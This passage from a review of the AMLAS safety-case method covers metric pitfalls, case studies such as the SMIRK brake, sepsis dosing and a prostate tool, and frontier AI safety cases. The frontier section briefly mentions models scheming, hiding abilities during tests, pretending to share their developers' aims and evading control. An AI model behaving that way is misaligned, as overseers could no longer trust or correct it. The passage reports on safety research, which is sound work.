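The 2021 version of this stage focused more on predicting the model's mistakes. The team logged them and showed that the rest of the system could tolerate them. In one example from Hawkins and colleagues, a pedestrian detector needs to be only 80% accurate because the car uses the majority result from several frames.

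### Does the metric capture the safety requirements?

A mean average precision of 0.90 does not guarantee that the detector finds a stop sign in 95% of frames. Suppose it finds the sign in 92% of frames, with no false alarms, and never finds it in the rest. Its average precision is then 0.92, which meets the machine-learning requirement of 0.90 even though the detector fails the 95% safety requirement from which it was derived.

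Precision also depends on how often stop signs appear in the test. A detector might find 95% of signs and give a false alarm in 1% of frames without one. On 1,000 frames with a sign and 1,000 without, it would make 950 correct detections and 10 false ones, a precision of about 99%. On a drive where only one frame in 1,000 contains a sign, it would make about ten false detections for every correct one.

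The position requirement has a similar problem, because intersection over union measures how much two boxes overlap, not distance in metres. If the car judges distance from a sign's apparent size, a box that is 10% too small in both width and height makes a sign 80 metres away seem almost nine metres farther. But the box can still score 0.81, well above the usual minimum.

Paterson and colleagues say the team must separately justify the 0.90 precision threshold by showing that it satisfies all three safety requirements, which involves calculating real distances from the development images. They word this check to say that a box that fails the threshold should also break the 1.2-metre limit, but a safety case needs the reverse, that any box that breaks the limit also fails the threshold. They list how to define precise metrics among the questions that AMLAS leaves open.

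Averages can also obscure which errors matter. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) criticises standard overlap measures for treating many kinds of error alike. In *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), detectors did much better on a safety score than on the usual measures in a simulated rural scene, because the object they mostly missed was too far away to matter. The usual measures can also understate a dangerous error, since missing a stop sign at 10 metres lowers average precision no more than missing one at 80.

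York researchers Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) write in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* that neither AMLAS nor SACE, York's companion method for whole systems, gives detailed guidance on defining machine learning safety requirements. Later that year, in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) attempted a full derivation of these requirements for a car that keeps itself in its lane on a motorway.

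Shahbeigi and colleagues started with the requirement that the probability of the car leaving its safe area be below one in 100 million per hour, and from this derived a required recall above 0.910 and precision above 0.995. Setting separate limits makes it harder for a good score on one to hide a bad score on the other. The derivation still relies on judgement at an important point. For errors that tend to persist from frame to frame, the calculation gave a minimum accuracy of 0.973, but the researchers settled on 0.889, which allows about four times as many errors, citing other protections in the car and validation results.

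*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, gives an example closer to the stop sign. A system uses a camera on a taxiing aircraft to detect "No Entry" signs, and it must not fail to confirm a sign in more than two out of 10,000 taxi operations. It examines 12 images and confirms the sign if the detector finds it in at least six. Pai calculates that a detection rate of 90% per image is enough. At that rate, if misses were independent, the system would overlook about one sign in 20,000.

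Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent. In the extreme case, a detector that misses a sign in one image misses it in all 12, and the system would overlook one sign in ten. Pai accepts the assumption of independence for setting the requirement but not for verifying it; verification requires realistic, correlated data. For the stop-sign car, the verification team would have to test whole approaches to a junction, because separate images cannot show whether the detector tends to miss the same sign repeatedly.

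## Who has used the guidance, and where does it fall short?

The best-documented applications of AMLAS are an emergency brake for cars, a program that recommends treatment for sepsis, a satellite that reports wildfires, and a tool that helps pathologists diagnose prostate cancer. Only the prostate tool has published results from everyday use. None of the studies compared a team that used AMLAS with one that did not, so they cannot show whether the method prevents accidents.

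### An emergency brake in a simulator

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe what they believe is the first full use of AMLAS by people outside York. The team came from the Swedish research institute RISE, Lund University and four engineering firms. They built SMIRK, which brakes a car when a pedestrian is in its path, and published both the code and the safety case. SMIRK runs only on simulated country roads, yet its safety case needed 34 pieces of evidence and documentation.

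Like the stop-sign example, SMIRK uses a YOLO detector. A monitor then rejects any detected object that looks too unlike the pedestrians in the training images. The monitor is a second neural network, trained to reproduce pictures of pedestrians. If it reproduces a detected object badly, SMIRK ignores the detection. Borg and colleagues tested the detector with and without this monitor.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
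|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five frames with two or more misses, within 80 metres | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone exceeded the limit on false detections, which could make the car brake unnecessarily. With the monitor added, the system made about a fourteenth as many false detections but missed about 18 times as many pedestrians within 50 metres. SMIRK then met all four requirements because the team had set a generous limit on misses. The last requirement guards against clusters of misses.

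With the monitor on, SMIRK missed 226 of the 1,031 partly hidden pedestrians, or 22%. Such pedestrians made up only 0.5% of the verification data, so the misses barely affected the overall score. Borg and colleagues recorded this weakness in their log of expected errors.

The team also tested the whole simulated car in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, and the car avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second (36 mph) and hit him at almost full speed. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away and the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second before hitting him. SMIRK had detected both pedestrians in the first possible frame, so a better detector would not have prevented either collision.

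Some of the team's lessons concern the simulator. A simulated road contains only what somebody adds to it, so the training images had very few objects that a detector might mistake for a person. Adding cylinders helped, but real roads have more varied objects, such as postboxes, statues and people on advertisements. The monitor also struggled to tell cylinders from pedestrians at close range, and the team switched it off for anything nearer than 10 metres.

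The team also removed most of the record of which partner had done what, because the industrial partners were very reluctant to accept any hint of liability. If firms are this cautious about a simulated car, they are unlikely to publish safety cases for real ones.

### Sepsis and wildfires

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a program from Imperial College London that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. The program learnt from past intensive-care records by reinforcement learning, with a reward when the patient survived for 90 days. The team, from Imperial and York, defined four kinds of dangerous decision, such as giving no vasopressors and little or no fluid to a patient with very low blood pressure. They then retrained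 the program with a penalty for each such decision.

The records contained 984,269 dosing decisions by doctors, of which 21,489 were one of the four dangerous kinds. At the same points, the original program would have made 20,079 dangerous decisions and the retrained one 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the doctors. No patient received any of the recommended doses.

This result is weaker than it sounds because the team penalised the program for the same decisions they later counted, and they did the counting in the training data. Some of the doctors' "dangerous" decisions may also have been sensible. Doctors gave little or no treatment in 54% of the cases of very low blood pressure, and tended to do so when the patient was otherwise less ill. Festor and colleagues call the original program a proof of concept that nobody should use as it stands.

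*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a different sepsis model that at first recommended sudden large changes in vasopressor dose in 35% of cases, against 3% for doctors. Such changes can cause dangerously low or high blood pressure. York researchers followed AMLAS to change the model's inputs and penalise sudden large dose changes, and the figure fell to 8%, still nearly three times the doctors' rate. Checking only for the AI Clinician's four dangerous decisions would not have revealed the problem.

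The wildfire system has a neural network on board a satellite, which looks for fires in the satellite's images and sends their locations to the ground. Hawkins and three co-authors applied every stage of AMLAS to it, according to Paterson and colleagues. They considered two hazards: the emergency services might miss a fire, or a false alarm might send crews to the wrong place. Habli and colleagues list the resulting requirements:

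- The system locates a fire to within 200 metres.
- It alerts the emergency services within three hours of the fire starting.
- It identifies 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures.
- It raises no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month.

These are targets rather than results, and the 95% excludes any fire that the satellite does not capture. If a fire starts just after the satellite passes and the next pass is four hours later, even a perfect neural network cannot meet the three-hour limit.

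### The prostate tool in hospitals

Paige, an American company, makes software that examines digital slides of prostate tissue. It labels each slide as suspicious or not, puts a crosshair on the most suspicious point, maps the other suspicious areas and grades any cancer. A pathologist makes the diagnosis. Three National Health Service (NHS) trusts in England tried the software in the Articulate Pro study. Researchers from York, Oxford and Paige drew on one of the three sites to write a safety case for using it, *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025).

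They first mapped how tissue, slides and results move through the hospital. At each step they considered what would happen if the software's output was missing, unwanted, early, late or incorrect. They identified eight hazards, from a missed cancer to a delayed result, and several occurred in practice. On one slide the crosshair pointed at healthy tissue while 0.6 millimetres of cancer lay elsewhere, although the map did show the cancer. In an earlier study, before Paige added the map, a misplaced crosshair had led a pathologist to change a correct diagnosis of cancer to benign.

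Paterson and colleagues count this work as an application of AMLAS, but the hazards it revealed were less new than their account suggests. When Jia and colleagues compared their list with the developer's, four of the eight hazards were more precise versions of a general one the developer had already listed, wrong grading or measurement of a cancer.

However, the hospital added a new source of risk. It would not let Paige's software see patients' identities, so another system removed them from the slides and matched the results to the patients afterwards. A mistake in this process could give one patient another's result. To prevent this, pathologists open the results through a link unique to each patient. Tests of the model alone would not have exposed this risk, because it came from the hospital's computer systems.

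*An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, May 2026) gives the clinical results. Pathologists at two hospitals wrote each report unaided and then looked at the software's output. They changed 21 of 386 reports, five of them in ways that might have affected the patient's care. Later, pathologists at all three hospitals could see the output from the start. They ordered extra laboratory stains for fewer patients, with a drop from 39% to 24% at one hospital. Reports at that hospital also arrived about 30 hours sooner, but the other two had no statistically significant change in reporting time.

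In July the University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) presented these findings as evidence of safe use. The findings are encouraging, and at least two of the hospitals are adopting the software for the long term. But Browning and colleagues did not track patient outcomes and had no independent panel to establish the correct diagnoses. They also evaluated the software, not the safety case, so nobody knows whether the pathologists would have done worse without Jia's analysis.

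### How far the uptake goes

Paterson and colleagues say that AMLAS has supported guidance in healthcare, defence and the car industry. The healthcare example is the strongest, because NHS Digital published supplementary guidance adapting the method for its sector. The defence example is a guide to AI assurance from Dstl, the defence laboratory, and the car industry example is ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification on AI safety in road vehicles. "Supported" could mean anything from a citation to a large influence on the text. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's objectives have an even weaker link to AMLAS, since a company can meet them with AMLAS or another form of argument.

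York's account of the uptake lists no regulator that requires AMLAS. Some regulators do require safety cases. In England, for example, the clinical safety standard DCB0160 requires one when a hospital introduces health software. The hospital can use AMLAS for the machine-learning part or build the argument another way, as Jia and colleagues largely did by starting from the clinical workflow.

### From one component to the whole system

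SMIRK's two collisions show why a safety case for a detector is not enough. Paterson and colleagues accept this and say that teams must combine AMLAS with guidance on the wider system. York's own such guidance is SACE, whose top claim is that the system remains safe enough throughout its working life. A team supports this claim with one argument about the conditions the designers planned for and another about operation outside them. For the hospital's linen cart, the second argument might cover a porter sending it down a steep ramp. Engineers then use the hazards to set requirements for the whole cart, and use those to set the requirements for its detector, where AMLAS begins.

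This wider view can make the learned component easier to assure. Habli and colleagues give the example of a drone with a learned flight controller. A monitor can block any command that would change the drone's direction too violently, so the safety case need not prove that the controller never issues such a command. Monitoring an image classifier is harder because the system usually has no correct answer to compare with the classifier's output.

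Borg and colleagues paired AMLAS with a draft of ISO 21448, the car industry's standard on hazards that arise when nothing has broken, and found the two compatible. They used ISO 21448 to consider the sensors, software and brakes together, and AMLAS to decide what evidence to collect about the detector.

The second limit is the kind of AI that AMLAS covers. York wrote it for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Teams have stretched it to reinforcement learning, as in the sepsis work, but Paterson and colleagues say that it is not primarily meant for generative AI such as large language models. Habli and colleagues proposed the BIG Argument in 2025 partly to fill this gap. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded", and it joins four arguments into one safety case:

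- an ethics argument, based on York's PRAISE framework
- a safety argument for each system, based on SACE
- a safety argument for each model with a specific purpose, based on AMLAS
- a safety argument for any general-purpose model

Suppose a hospital uses a large language model to draft discharge letters. The general-purpose argument would cover dangers that the model poses in any setting, such as giving instructions for making a weapon. The specific argument would show that the drafts rarely leave out an allergy or a change of medicine. In the system argument, the hospital would have to show that doctors have time to read each draft and feel able to correct it. The ethics argument would cover, among other things, whether patients with unusual conditions receive worse letters than other patients.

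PRAISE starts from four principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting people's autonomy, and justice. Its top claim is that the benefits, the remaining risks and any limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed. The developer must show, for instance, that no group bears the risk without receiving any benefit. PRAISE would have helped with McDermid's care robot, a case the Body of Knowledge left without guidance. Under PRAISE, the hospital must consider nurses and patients separately and justify the trade-off, but the method does not specify how many prevented back injuries would justify one fall. Habli and colleagues admit that there are few practical methods for turning ethical principles into requirements.

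For general-purpose models, BIG adapts a 2024 framework by Joshua Clymer and others. For each dangerous capability, the developer argues either that the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome or that some control reduces the risk. Habli and colleagues add that the developer must define terms such as "unacceptable outcome", and they connect this argument to the system in which the model will work.

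Nobody has yet shown that the whole structure works on a single system. Habli and colleagues illustrate the ethics part with a robot that helps people dress, the system part with drones, infusion pumps and the wildfire satellite, and the AMLAS part with a sepsis example. They use government tests of Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the general-purpose part. They acknowledge that safety arguments for such models still lack independent scrutiny, and they call for case studies on real systems. Applying all four arguments to the discharge-letter example would be a fair test, because it would show whether a doubt about the model changes what the hospital does.

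### Safety cases for frontier AI

A conventional safety case covers a specified use in a specified setting, but the developer of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models, may not know how people will use it. Developers have therefore concentrated on what a model can do. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and Britain's AI Security Institute has published safety case outlines and templates. Many of these concern catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developers' control.

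York researchers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think this work uses the term "safety case" without enough of the method. They object mainly to when the cases are made. Most frontier safety cases justify releasing a finished model, usually by arguing that tests have not found a dangerous capability or that safeguards seem to control it. In aviation, they argue, an engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and the final tests are only part of the evidence. They think a frontier safety case should likewise cover the choice of training data, the training itself, the release and what the developer does afterwards.

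Feakins and colleagues also object to the narrow choice of hazards. Clymer and his co-authors define a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. It is unclear whether a model accidentally trained to pursue the wrong goal counts as a hazard before the damage reaches that level. A flattering chatbot that worsens someone's mental illness would probably never count. More basic faults include a template for cyberattacks in which the claim that the model poses no new risk rests directly on test results, with no argument for why those results are sufficient.

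Developers have reasonable replies to some of this. Clymer and his co-authors deliberately limited their framework to deployment decisions and said that others could adapt it to training. Testing capabilities also makes sense for a model with no fixed use. Habli and colleagues accept that a model that hides its abilities during tests is worrying in any setting. Feakins and colleagues credit developers with rigorous testing and with publishing the risks they find. They cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research reported reducing scheming, where a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. A conventional safety case would also name the person who accepts the remaining risk.

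It is harder to say how much frontier developers should copy from older industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that developers cannot justify safety cases by pointing to their record in nuclear power or aviation while leaving out the methods those industries used. This is a fair point, but the record is uncertain. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that industries adopted safety cases because they seemed sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work. The inquiry into the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft showed that safety cases can become a paperwork exercise. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has raised a similar worry about frontier AI, arguing that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

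Some older methods may not transfer at all. British safety law generally requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so a company can stop reducing a risk when further work would cost grossly more than it is worth. Feakins and colleagues suggest using this principle even where the possible harm is the end of humanity. But if that harm is effectively infinite, as they say it appears to be, no cost is out of proportion, and a developer following the principle could never stop reducing the risk.

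They also sketch a better safety case in GSN. Its top claim is that a frontier system does not lead to a catastrophe, and it covers two dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. For each danger, the developer has to show controls during development, at release and afterwards. The sketch shows where evidence on training would go, which many earlier outlines left vague. But its evidence comes from published research on various models, so a developer would have to replace it with results for its own model before anyone could judge whether that model was safe.
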